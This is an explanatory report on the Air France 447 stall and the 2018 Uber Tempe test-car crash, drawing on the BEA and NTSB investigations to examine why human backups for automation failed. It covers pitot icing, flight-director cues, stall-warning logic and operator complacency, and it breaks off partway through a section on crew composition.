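# Air France 447 and the 2018 Uber Tempe crash: what the investigations show about human backups for automation

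## What a human fallback is, and the two systems that relied on one

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation authority, ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure the aircraft's airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the two copilots at the controls put the aircraft into a stall from which it never recovered.

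On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

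Both systems relied on a human fallback, a person expected to take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits. Engineers build and test an automated system for a certain range of conditions, called its design envelope. Can they rely on a supervising person when conditions fall outside that range?

### Airspeed, automatic flight and stall on the A330

An airliner calculates its airspeed from two pressures. A forward-facing tube called a pitot probe measures total pressure, which is the static pressure of the surrounding air plus the pressure created by the aircraft's motion. Separate sensors measure static pressure alone. At low speeds, the difference between the two equals half the air's density times the square of the airspeed. At airliner speeds, the computers use a version of the formula that accounts for the compression of the air.

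The A330 has three pitot probes feeding three independent computers, so the flight controls can discard one reading that differs from the other two. This helps much less when the same cloud affects all three probes. Electric heaters keep the probes free of ice, but at high altitude ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater and drain holes can remove them. The measured total pressure then falls towards static pressure, and the displayed speed falls with it. In an example from the BEA, an A330 at 35,000 feet displays 97 knots instead of the correct 272 when a blockage cuts its measured Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) from 0.8 to 0.3. The blockage usually clears by itself in a minute or two.

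The probes' design had known limits. European certification rules required tests for icing by supercooled water droplets, in conditions up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. Airbus's own stricter specification included ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition a crew might meet. Scientists also knew little about the make-up of clouds above 30,000 feet, and Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet.

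In cruise, the autopilot steers the aircraft and holds its altitude, while the autothrust sets engine power. Both switch off unless at least two air-data computers agree. When they switch off, the "cavalry charge" alarm sounds, a red message appears, and the thrust stays locked at its last value until a pilot takes over. The pilot flying then handles the controls by hand, while the pilot not flying monitors and runs the procedures.

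Even then, the pilot does not move the control surfaces directly. A sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far each surface should move using a set of rules that Airbus calls a control law. Under normal law, the computers impose limits that let a pilot hold the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft. If the computers reject the airspeed readings, they switch to alternate law. The stick still raises and lowers the nose in much the same way, but the automatic protection against stalling is gone.

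The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift depends on the square of the airspeed and on a coefficient that rises with the angle of attack, up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle the coefficient falls, so raising the nose further reduces lift. This is a stall, and it can happen even with the engines at full power. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, which loses some height. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning in alternate law. The A330 did not display the angle to its pilots. Their cues were a recorded voice calling "stall", followed by a cricket sound, and the shaking of the airframe that begins as a stall approaches.

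### Perception and braking in Uber's test car

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a 2017 Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system, the sensors and software that drove the car without human input. A lidar unit on the roof measured the distance to objects in every direction, out to more than 100 metres, by timing the return of laser pulses. Eight radars did the same with radio waves, out to 180 metres. Eleven cameras supplied images, which the software also used to read signs and traffic lights.

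According to the NTSB, the software handled each object in three steps. It detected the object and began tracking its position and speed, classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and then predicted its path. The prediction was based partly on the object's earlier positions and partly on a goal assigned to its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classed as "other" got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. Repeated changes could therefore leave the system with no usable record of which way the object was moving.

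If an object's predicted path crossed the car's, the software adjusted speed or steering, usually gently. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or braking that built up faster than a set rate. When the system detected an emergency, it began "action suppression", holding back braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber added this delay because false alarms could have made the car brake violently without need. The system gave the operator no sound or light signal when the delay began. If the danger remained after the delay and braking up to the permitted limit would avoid the collision, the car braked up to that limit. If that would not avoid the collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed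 the car gradually.

The Volvo came from the factory with a separate automatic emergency braking system, which brakes when a collision is imminent, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Uber also set an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to operate. Around Tempe, the system was meant to drive at up to 45 mph on urban and rural routes that Uber had mapped in advance, but not on highways. It could operate by day or night, in most weather short of heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage outside the mapped routes, but the operator had to judge whether the weather was suitable.

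An operational design domain specifies where a system may drive, but it is a poor guide to what the system can handle there. The stretch of road where Herzberg died was inside this domain, and it was dry and lit, but the software could not reliably handle a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's system never assigned pedestrians the goal of making such a crossing, and could predict one only by tracking the person steadily under the correct label.

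### A takeover on alarm and a takeover without one

An alarm alerted the pilots of flight 447 that the automation had stopped flying the aircraft, so they did not have to notice this themselves. The alarm did not indicate the cause, and they still had to hold the aircraft steady by hand at high altitude, work out what had failed and find the right procedure.

The vehicle operator faced nearly the opposite problem. Pressing the brake took no diagnosis or rare skill, and touching the brake or the wheel was enough to disengage the software, but nothing prompted her to do it. Uber instructed her to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and step in when a collision threatened. The car sounded an alarm before it left a mapped area and when a sensor failed, which were conditions the software could recognise. It had no such check for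 wrong predictions, so when it misjudged the pedestrian, no alarm sounded until the car had almost reached her.

The two accidents thus tested different abilities, and a good record at one is weak evidence of ability at the other. A pilot who handles every sudden disconnection well may still be poor at monitoring a system that fails without warning. An alert driver may not know what to do when an alarm sounds and they have to take over a machine in an unfamiliar state.

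### The belief in the backup, and Bainbridge's objection

Before 2009, aviation safety depended on settled assumptions about what crews would do. Certification sorts failures into four grades of severity, from minor to catastrophic, and Airbus graded a sudden loss of airspeed readings "major", the second lowest. It based that grade on the existence of a training programme for the procedure. European regulators also assumed that crews had basic handling skills and had learned the checklists for their aircraft type. The BEA later wrote of this safety model that when a design depends on the crew to act, "it is always supposed that they will be capable of initial control" and of diagnosing the problem quickly enough to find the right procedure.

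This belief was defensible. The failure was brief, the airframe and engines were sound, and the remedy was to set a known nose angle and thrust until the readings came back. An aircraft in the air also cannot be switched off, as some factory processes can. Uber's plan for emergencies likewise relied on an attentive operator to recognise a hazard and take control in time.

The best-known objection, Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), was by then a quarter of a century old. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She started from the designer who regards human operators as unreliable and tries to remove them. Such a designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves people with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. This removes the easy parts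 of the job and makes the remaining hard parts harder.

One reason is that manual skill fades without use, especially the fine sense of how much to move a control and when. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect like a beginner and make the process swing back and forth. They also cannot easily tell whether the original fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. And since people take over mostly when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

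Knowledge also suffers, because people most easily recall what they use often and barely retain what they learned in a classroom without practice. Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over in seconds has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

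Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed to detect rare faults, but someone must then notice when an alarm fails. The computer is also used because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, so the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

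She recommended regular manual control or simulator practice, responses rehearsed well enough to give operators more time, and training in general problem-solving for faults that no simulator can include. Where a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. The most successful automation, which needs human intervention least often, might require the most spending on training.

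This diagnosis has held up well, but it draws on laboratory and plant studies and doesn't estimate how often human backups fail. The half-hour limit also fits the Tempe crash only loosely. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it crashed, on city streets where plenty happens, and its operator was streaming a television show. Automation complacency fits that case better. It means monitoring an automated system poorly, typically because the system rarely fails, so a supervisor is less likely to catch a failure the better the system performs. The NTSB reviewed research on complacency from air traffic control, aviation, shipping and simulated industrial plants, and found consistent evidence that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation for failures.

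### What a safety investigation is for

Most information about the two accidents comes from official investigations with a narrow purpose. The BEA states that it investigates solely to improve aviation safety, does not apportion blame or liability, and works separately from any judicial proceedings. The NTSB also does not assign fault, and its regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding with no adverse parties. Federal law bars the use of any part of its accident reports in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident.

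Neither rule stops investigators from describing human error. The NTSB must determine a probable cause, and in the Tempe case it named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, with failings at Uber and in Arizona's oversight among the contributing factors. The board uses this account of how the crash happened to make recommendations to those who could prevent another. The order of the causes is not a ranking of guilt, though readers may easily take it for one.

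The French investigators came closest to examining human fallbacks in general. Their human factors group, which included pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science, tried to determine whether the responses on flight 447 were specific to that crew, common among Air France crews, or likely from any airline crew in the same situation. The remedy depends on the answer, because a weakness that most pilots share calls for different changes than one specific to that crew.

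## Air France 447 from autopilot disconnection to impact

### The captain hands over

Flight 447 carried three pilots so that each could rest during the night. Since Rio, the captain had sat in the left seat as pilot not flying, and a 32-year-old copilot had sat in the right seat as pilot flying. Shortly before 2:00 (all times are in UTC), the captain woke the second copilot, aged 37, to replace him in the left seat.

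The captain stayed for the briefing but let the pilot flying give it. The pilot flying told his colleague to expect more of the light turbulence they had just met. He said they were in a cloud layer and could not climb much because the air was warmer than forecast. An attempt to log on to Dakar's air traffic control by data link had also failed. The captain gave them the Dakar radio frequencies and left the cockpit at 2:01:58.

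The captain left no instructions for crossing the belt of equatorial storms ahead, and did not tell the two copilots, when both were present, which of them was in charge. He had earlier implied that it would be the pilot flying, who had 2,936 flying hours, compared with his colleague's 6,547. The BEA questioned that choice, but found nothing missing from the information he handed over that would have changed what followed.

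At 2:06 the pilot flying warned the cabin crew to expect rougher air in about two minutes. The pilot not flying turned up the sensitivity of his weather radar and suggested going left, and the crew turned 12 degrees. They also switched on the engine anti-icing and reduced the selected speed from Mach 0.82 to 0.80. To slow the aircraft, the autothrust cut the engines' fan speed, the usual measure of thrust, to 84% of its reference value, while level flight needed about 95%. Such a reduction would normally have been brief, but the thrust soon locked at that level.

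### The first 46 seconds

The *FDR Chronology*, an appendix to the BEA's report, shows the aircraft at 35,044 feet with its nose 1.8 degrees above the horizon just before the autopilot disconnected. The flight ended 4 minutes and 23 seconds later.

The flight data recorder stored about 1,300 parameters, and the investigators matched its data to the cockpit voice recording to within about a tenth of a second. The data included the airspeed on the left display and the standby instrument, but not on the right display, in front of the pilot flying. The BEA partly reconstructed the right display's airspeed from computers recovered from the seabed.

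At 2:10:05 the left and right airspeed readings both dropped. The autopilot disconnected, its alarm sounded, and the flight controls switched to alternate law. A gust tipped the aircraft to the right, and within two seconds it had rolled 8.4 degrees. The pilot flying said, "I have the controls," then moved his stick to the left and pulled it back.

The airspeed displayed on the left recovered for a moment, then fell from about 275 knots to 60. That reading was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby airspeed for 54 and the right-hand airspeed for at most 61. The altitude displays were also wrong, because the A330-200 uses its Mach number to correct its static pressure readings. The false drop in Mach lowered the altitude shown on the right by about 330 feet and made that display indicate a descent of about 600 feet per minute.

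The pilot flying was now moving the stick almost from stop to stop to control the roll, while still pulling back. In about ten seconds the nose rose to 11 degrees, and the climb rate later peaked at 7,000 feet per minute. The stall warning sounded twice, each time for less than a second, and the pilot not flying asked, "What is that?"

At this stage, the pilot flying needed only to make small corrections in roll, leave the pitch alone, and restore the thrust fairly soon. The BEA simulated the aircraft with no input from him and found that it would have kept rolling slowly, with little change in pitch or altitude. The thrust mattered because alternate law keeps the aircraft on its path as the speed decays, so with too little thrust it will eventually stall even if no one touches the stick.

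At 2:10:16 the pilot not flying said, "We've lost the speeds," and the pilot flying made a similar remark at almost the same time. Both had noticed the fault within about 11 seconds, but neither called for the procedure for it. The pilot not flying read out the messages on the central warning screen, including the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law, in no clear order. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the screen showed no message about this. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

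At 2:10:23 the engines came out of thrust lock and began to speed up. The aircraft was already climbing at 6,000 feet per minute. The pilot not flying then noticed the climb, said "According to all three you're climbing," and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying agreed and eased the nose down, but only enough to slow the climb. At 2:10:36, at about 37,000 feet, the left airspeed display became correct again and read 223 knots.

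By 2:10:49 the nose was a little more than 6 degrees up, the roll was under control and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. The BEA called the instructions from the pilot not flying imprecise, because he gave no target for altitude or nose angle, but judged them sufficient for the short term. If the pilot flying had kept lowering the nose until the aircraft descended, it would have regained speed and stayed within its limits.

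The pilot not flying apparently took the lower nose as a sign that the correction was under way, and went back to dealing with the failure. He switched the right-hand display to the third air-data computer, presumably to give his colleague a correct speed reading. The probe feeding that computer was still blocked, while the right-hand probe had cleared by 2:10:46 at the latest. The switch therefore kept a wrong speed on the pilot flying's display until about 2:11:06. After making the switch, the pilot not flying began calling the captain.

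### What the flight directors displayed

Each pilot's main display also had a flight director, a pair of green bars that show how to steer. The vertical bar guides roll and the horizontal bar guides pitch. When they form a centred cross, the aircraft is following the path the autopilot's computers have calculated.

After an airspeed failure, the autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot re-engages them. The flight director function remained switched on, although its bars disappeared when fewer than two air-data computers gave valid readings. About a second after two computers agreed again, the bars came back by themselves, sometimes with a new target.

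Until 2:10:08 the flight director bars showed the pilots how to hold the cruise altitude, and they did so again when they reappeared for four seconds at 2:10:17. When they returned at 2:10:26, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. The horizontal bar first indicated that the nose should be lowered, in line with the pilot flying's inputs, and then that it should be raised, just as his colleague was asking him to descend. The bars disappeared at 2:10:36 and, apart from one second at 2:10:42, did not reappear until 2:10:47, four seconds before the continuous stall warning. They then remained until 2:11:40, with a target of a 1,400-foot-per-minute climb.

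An aircraft that is losing speed has to raise its nose higher and higher to keep climbing at a fixed rate. The BEA estimated that the flight director bars could have led the pilot flying to a nose angle of about 12.5 degrees, when he needed to lower the nose. The new target appeared only in a line of small text on the display, which neither pilot read out. A pilot who missed it could reasonably have thought that the bars still led back to level cruise. The bars' reappearance was also misleading because they disappear when the data are bad, so they seemed trustworthy when they returned.

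The procedure for unreliable airspeed told pilots to switch off the flight directors, but this crew did not. It is less certain whether the pilot flying followed the flight director bars. The recorder did not store the bars' position, so the investigators had to recalculate it, more accurately for some periods than for others. After the stall warning began, the aircraft's nose angle stayed close to the horizontal bar and on average slightly above it, which is consistent with the pilot following the bar but doesn't prove that he did.

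### What the climb cost in speed

The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet in a minute, far faster than its engines alone could lift it, so the rest of the energy had to come from its speed. At its recommended maximum altitude, about 37,400 feet that night, an A330 at full climb thrust can be relied on to climb at only 300 feet per minute.

Suppose that thrust exactly balances drag, so that the sum of kinetic energy and height energy stays constant. For each kilogram of aircraft:

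½v₁² = ½v₂² + gh

Here v₁ and v₂ are the true airspeeds before and after the climb, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and h is the height gained. At 35,000 feet in a standard atmosphere, Mach 0.8 is a true airspeed of 461 knots, or 237 metres per second, and 3,000 feet is 914 metres:

v₂ = √(237² − 2 × 9.81 × 914) ≈ 196 metres per second

That is about 380 knots, a loss of 81 knots or slightly more than a sixth.

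The cockpit displays calibrated airspeed, which is far below true airspeed at altitude and falls further below it as the air thins. The table gives the result as calibrated airspeed, and does the same for the first 2,000 feet of the climb.

| Altitude | Calculated display, thrust equal to drag | Recorded display |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 ft | 272 knots | about 275 knots |
| 37,000 ft | 229 knots | 223 knots (2:10:36) |
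| 38,000 ft | 206 knots | 185 knots (about 2:11:06) |

Over the first 2,000 feet of the climb, the exchange of speed for height explains nearly all of the lost speed. Over the last 1,000 feet, the aircraft lost 38 knots, compared with the 23 it would have lost from the exchange alone. Drag was by then well above thrust, because it grows steeply with the angle of attack. The aircraft's 185 knots at 38,000 feet corresponds to a true airspeed of about 343 knots, so it lost about a quarter of its original true airspeed over the whole climb, compared with a sixth from the exchange alone. These figures are approximate because the recorded altitudes are rounded and the air was about 11 °C warmer than standard. The warmth raises all the true airspeeds by two or three per cent but hardly affects the proportions.

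The exchange also works in reverse. A descent of 3,000 feet would have returned most of the speed that the climb had used up.

### The stall

At 2:10:51 the aircraft was at about 37,500 feet and still climbing, with its nose 7 degrees up and rising. The angle of attack reached about 6 degrees, the stall warning threshold at that speed, and the warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying pushed the thrust levers fully forward and pulled back on the stick. The stall procedure at the time called for full thrust, but also for reducing the angle of attack.

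Two seconds later the airframe began to shake. By 2:10:57 the angle of attack was about 10 degrees, and the shaking had probably reached a level that Airbus test pilots later considered a deterrent to going further. Neither copilot mentioned the warning or the shaking.

An arrow beside the speed scale predicts the airspeed ten seconds ahead from its recent changes. As the right-hand probe cleared, the measured speed jumped, and according to the BEA the arrow indicated acceleration around the moment the stall warning began. The aircraft was actually slowing down, and the arrow later changed to show this.

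Nine seconds into the warning, the aircraft passed the highest altitude that its engines could sustain. The BEA concluded that from this point only a nose-down input and a descent could bring it back within its limits. A few seconds later it passed the highest altitude at which its wings could hold it up at that speed. Momentum carried it on to about 38,000 feet, where it briefly moved horizontally with its nose angle and angle of attack both at 16 degrees. Then it began to fall. Meanwhile, the tailplane moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there until the end of the flight.

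At about 2:11:06 the standby and right-hand speeds became correct again, and all three displays agreed on 185 knots. The fault that had started the emergency was over after about a minute, but the flight controls remained in alternate law. For the next half-minute the displayed speeds were consistent and the stall warning sounded continuously, while the pilot flying kept applying nose-up inputs.

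The pilot flying then said, "I don't have control of the plane at all." At 2:11:37 the pilot not flying announced "controls to the left", took priority for his own stick and pushed it fully left twice. The pilot flying took priority back almost at once without saying so. On an A330, neither pilot can easily see what the other is doing with his stick. Both inputs by the pilot not flying were in roll, so they did nothing to lower the nose.

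The captain came in at about 2:11:42. The stall warning stopped within about three seconds, after sounding continuously for 54.

### Why the warning stopped and started again

The stall warning stopped because, as the stall deepened, the measured airspeeds fell too low for the computers to accept the angle-of-attack readings. Sensors on the fuselage measure this angle, and in alternate law the warning sounds when the highest valid reading passes a threshold. At very low airspeeds, too little air flows past the sensors for a reliable reading. To prevent false alarms, the designers made the computers discard the readings whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots.

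This rule works only if the measured airspeed is close to the real one. By 2:11:45 the angle of attack was above 40 degrees, and at that angle the forward-facing pitot probes registered only part of the pressure of the oncoming air. The measured speeds fell below 60 knots although the aircraft was moving much faster. The computers therefore discarded the angle-of-attack readings, and the stall warning stopped even though the aircraft was more deeply stalled than before.

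When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased and the measured speeds rose. The angle-of-attack readings became valid again, and because they were still far above the threshold, the stall warning sounded. When he raised the nose, the measured speeds fell, the readings became invalid, and the warning stopped. A pilot judging by the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended it.

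The stall warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45. The BEA found that the pilot flying pulled back as it sounded on two of these occasions, at about 2:12:52 and 2:13:52. The warning was never false, because the angle of attack exceeded the threshold every time.

Ice had probably cut short the two early stall warnings in a different way. According to the BEA's calculations, the first warning should have lasted about five seconds and a second should have followed at 2:10:17, but the crew heard only fragments. The warning threshold rises as Mach number falls. All three probes were iced, and their falsely low Mach readings raised the threshold to around 10 degrees, well above the actual angle of attack.

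### The descent

When the captain returned, the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, close to its altitude when he left, but it was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. Its nose was up, its engines were near full power, and it was rolling as far as 40 degrees to the right. The copilots told him they had lost control. The pilot not flying said he did not understand what was happening and that they had tried everything. The captain did not identify the stall either, with the stall warning starting and stopping and no valid speeds on the displays.

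The pilot flying said he had the impression that they "have speed", pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, the wing panels that slow an aircraft. For about 30 seconds he held his stick fully left and nose-up. At 2:12:02 he said that he had no more displays, and the pilot not flying said that they had no valid indications. About 15 seconds later the pilot flying made nose-down inputs. The angle of attack decreased, and the speed readings and the stall warning returned. But every valid angle of attack recorded from then on was at least 35 degrees, so the inputs were far from enough to end the stall.

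The BEA did not give an exact moment when recovery became impossible. It wrote that the continued nose-up or neutral stick after the climb made recovery "uncertain, even impossible", and that by the captain's return it was doubtless too late. But it also wrote that at about 2:12, near 31,500 feet, an extremely purposeful crew who understood the situation might perhaps have regained control. These judgements do not quite agree, though on either one the chance of recovery was remote at best by the time the captain could help. The BEA's simulation could not resolve the difference because it was valid only until 2:10:54 and relied on flight-test data that did not cover a deep stall. The BEA was much clearer about the first minute, when lowering the nose would have worked but every second of delay called for a firmer input.

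At 2:13:32 the pilot flying said they were about to reach 10,000 feet. About 15 seconds later both copilots were moving their sticks at the same time, and the pilot flying told his colleague to take the controls. The ground-proximity alarm began at 2:14:17 with "sink rate" and then "pull up".

The recordings ended at 2:14:28. The aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, with its nose 16.2 degrees up. Its speed over the water was 107 knots, so it was falling about as fast as it was moving forward. It had been flying north-east towards Paris and was now pointing west. The crew had sent no distress message.

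## Why the crew did not recover, according to the French investigation

### From the probes to the pilots

For almost two years, the French investigators worked without the flight recorders, relying on floating debris, autopsy reports and maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent automatically by data link. In the BEA's *Interim Report n°2 on the accident on 1st June 2009*, issued in December 2009, they inferred from the damage that the aircraft had probably hit the water intact, with its nose up and falling fast, though they could not determine why. The automatic messages showed trouble with the airspeed readings, but the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that the investigators thought this could not explain the crash on its own.

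After a failed search in spring 2010, searchers found the wreck on 2 April 2011 at a depth of 3,900 metres, and a recovery ship raised both recorders a month later. The explanation then shifted from the probes to the pilots. The BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447 on 1st June 2009* (2011), a short factual note from 27 May, reported that the aircraft had stalled with its engines working and that a pilot had mainly pulled back on his stick. In July, the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) added that neither copilot had called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure or mentioned the stall warning. Neither had received high-altitude training in that procedure or in flying by hand.

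These findings showed what the crew had done but not why, so the investigators set up the human factors group. The group's work became the basis for the accident scenario in the final report of July 2012.

### When designers can expect a crew to respond

The group started from the idea that people act on their mental picture of a situation, which may be wrong. A drilled reflex is the fastest response to a fault, but it needs a very specific trigger. Applying a rule takes longer, because the pilot must first identify the fault and recognise that the rule covers it. If neither works, the pilot has to rebuild the mental picture from general knowledge, which is slow and takes attention away from flying.

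From this the BEA derived five conditions for a good chance that a crew will respond as designers expect:

- The signs of the problem stand out enough to pull the crew away from whatever they are doing.
- The signs are credible and relevant.
- The crew can identify the problem very quickly from the instruments or, failing that, through specific training.
- The crew has rehearsed the immediate actions until they follow automatically, without any need to understand the problem further.
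- No other signal suggests a different action, or pushes the crew to work out what is happening first.

The loss of airspeed readings on flight 447 met few of these conditions. The autopilot alarm was far more noticeable than the drop in displayed speed, so the crew knew that something was wrong before they knew what. They recognized that they had lost the speed readings, but then they also began to doubt instruments that were working. The pilot not flying also switched the source of his colleague's attitude data, although nothing was wrong with that data.

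Identifying the problem was even harder. An automatic check designed to detect several blocked probes had worked, but the central screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust. These messages appeared in quick succession and looked like separate failures. Training did not make up for this. All three pilots had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous 15 months, but at low altitude and with no warning messages.

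The procedure also did not require the immediate actions in every case. Air France had split the Airbus procedure into an emergency manoeuvre, which pilots performed from memory, and a longer checklist. The manoeuvre applied only if the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, which pilots tended to associate with flying near the ground. When Air France asked about the procedure in September 2008, Airbus answered that the memory actions were for situations that compromised safety, and that cruise was not one of them. A crew that followed this advice would have gone straight to the checklist. But Air France's checklist had no reminder for crews who had skipped the manoeuvre to switch off the automatic systems, including the flight directors, whose bars later indicated a climb.

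Those bars were the clearest breach of the last condition. The warning screen also showed no minimum speed, which could have led a pilot to think that flying too fast was the main danger.

The model explains well why nobody called for the procedure, but it does not explain the climb. The BEA examined 13 earlier losses of airspeed in cruise on A330s and the closely related A340, and found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure or its memory actions. Four of the crews had not correctly identified the problem. Yet the aircraft varied in altitude by only about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents, and all stayed within their limits. The sample was limited to flights with recorded data and crew reports, but it shows that crews could keep control without applying the procedure.

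### Surprise and the first pull on the stick

Psychologists distinguish startle from surprise, and flight 447 involved both. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports a recent simulator experiment that used sudden, loud or threatening events to startle pilots and rare or hard-to-explain ones to surprise them. The autopilot alarm was sudden and loud, and the crew could not explain it.

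The BEA considered surprise in the first seconds a normal reaction for any crew. It also thought that the pilot flying was already tense. He had repeatedly raised the idea of climbing out of the cloud, and the captain had neither agreed nor given a clear reason to stay. The pilot flying also seemed not to recognise a smell of ozone, and ice crystals were rattling against the aircraft. The autopilot's disconnection confirmed his vague worries.

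He also had a plausible reason for his first pull on the stick. The nose had just dropped by about two degrees in turbulence, and his display falsely indicated a loss of altitude. Startle could have turned a reasonable correction into an excessive one. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues that partly supports this. They tested 18 pilots on a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly and performed the procedures less correctly when the event surprised them. This is consistent with the crew's confused start, but it does not explain why the pilot kept pulling for most of a minute.

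The closest precedent is a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003. Ice blocked at least two of an A330's probes at 36,000 feet, and when the autopilot disengaged, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose as high as 13 degrees, with an angle of attack of 10 degrees. But each time the stall warning sounded, the pilots pushed firmly forward, and over four minutes their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Other trained pilots could thus make the same first mistake as the pilot flying on flight 447, but unlike them, he did not reverse it.

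The BEA never settled why he did not. It ruled out a badly adjusted seat, and a check of the controls before take-off had shown that his sideways inputs did not also move the stick backwards. It left open several possibilities:

- He was absorbed in the rolling, the speed or the warning messages.
- He was carrying out, more or less consciously, the climb he had wanted earlier.
- The clear sky above the cloud attracted him.
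- He was too overloaded to attend to handling the aircraft.
- Turbulence masked the effects of his inputs.

The most important action in the accident therefore has no established explanation.

Unfamiliar handling probably made things worse. In the version of alternate law that took over, the stick moved the roll controls directly, so the pilot had to keep the wings level himself, while the computers still held the flight path in pitch. This difference may have led him to use large inputs in both roll and pitch. He had little chance to learn this handling, because airline pilots did not fly by hand at cruising altitude. They practiced stalls in the simulator at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before the stall warning is much larger, and they knew the warning was coming. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, but the BEA took the climb as a likely sign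 that the crew had not absorbed them.

### The stall warning

The safety model assumed that a crew would react to a stall warning within a few seconds. On flight 447, the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilots may not have noticed it, or may have heard it and not believed it.

The BEA cited several studies on why people ignore alarms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and Doll and colleagues (1984) linked this to alarms that are harsh, rare and unreliable. Under a heavy workload, switching attention to an alarm also takes mental effort needed for the current task, so the task, the response to the alarm, or both suffer. Experiments since Colavita (1974) have found that people tend to favour sight over sound when the two conflict. In a 2011 electrophysiological study of a piloting task, Scannella found signs that such conflicts lead busy people to disregard critical alarms.

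The cockpit closely matched these conditions. The altitude alert had already been sounding for some time, and the red and black strip that marks the stall speed had disappeared from the displays. Nothing visible confirmed the spoken stall warning, and the green bars indicated that the pilots should climb. The crew may therefore not have taken in the warning. This explanation fits the pilot flying less well, because he pushed the thrust levers fully forward as the warning began, and the BEA thought he probably did so in response to it.

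Evidence from other flights better supports the explanation that the crew did not believe the stall warning. The BEA compared reports from 17 similar events, including two of the 13 it had studied in detail. Almost all the crews that heard the stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. They had some reason to, since in alternate law ordinary turbulence can briefly push the angle of attack past the warning threshold without real danger. The BEA concluded that other crews would be liable to ignore the short early warnings, as this one did. It was also concerned that such warnings made an alarm that pilots almost never hear less credible.

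A belief that the aircraft could not stall may have added to this. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, a study of how people build explanations, uses flight 447 as an example and says manufacturers had led crews to believe this. Code7700, a pilot's website, points out in *Case Study Air France 447* that pilots spend all their flying time in normal law, where the belief is correct, and may keep it in alternate law, where it is false.

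The pilot flying may have feared that the aircraft was going too fast. He had reduced thrust four seconds before the stall warning, and he later remarked on the speed and tried to extend the speedbrakes. In cruise, the display shows the upper speed limit only about 10 knots above the aircraft's speed, while the lower limit is about 30 knots below it. The pilots' training materials also described buffet, the shaking of the airframe, as a sign of both stalling and flying too fast, although on the A330 it occurs only on the approach to a stall.

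This could explain why he combined full thrust with a raised nose. He may also have been following a procedure from the wrong phase of flight. Near the ground, the stall procedure called for full thrust and a nose angle of 12.5 degrees, about the same angle the flight director bars could have led him to. The BEA suggested that this match may have been the only thing that made sense to him.

### Two copilots without a captain

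The captain left the cockpit to rest just before the aircraft crossed the belt of equatorial storms. Waiting until it was through would have delayed his rest by only about 15 minutes, but most Air France captains rested at the same point. His absence also did not leave the cockpit short of experience, because the pilot not flying had 4,479 hours on the aircraft type, compared with the captain's 1,747.

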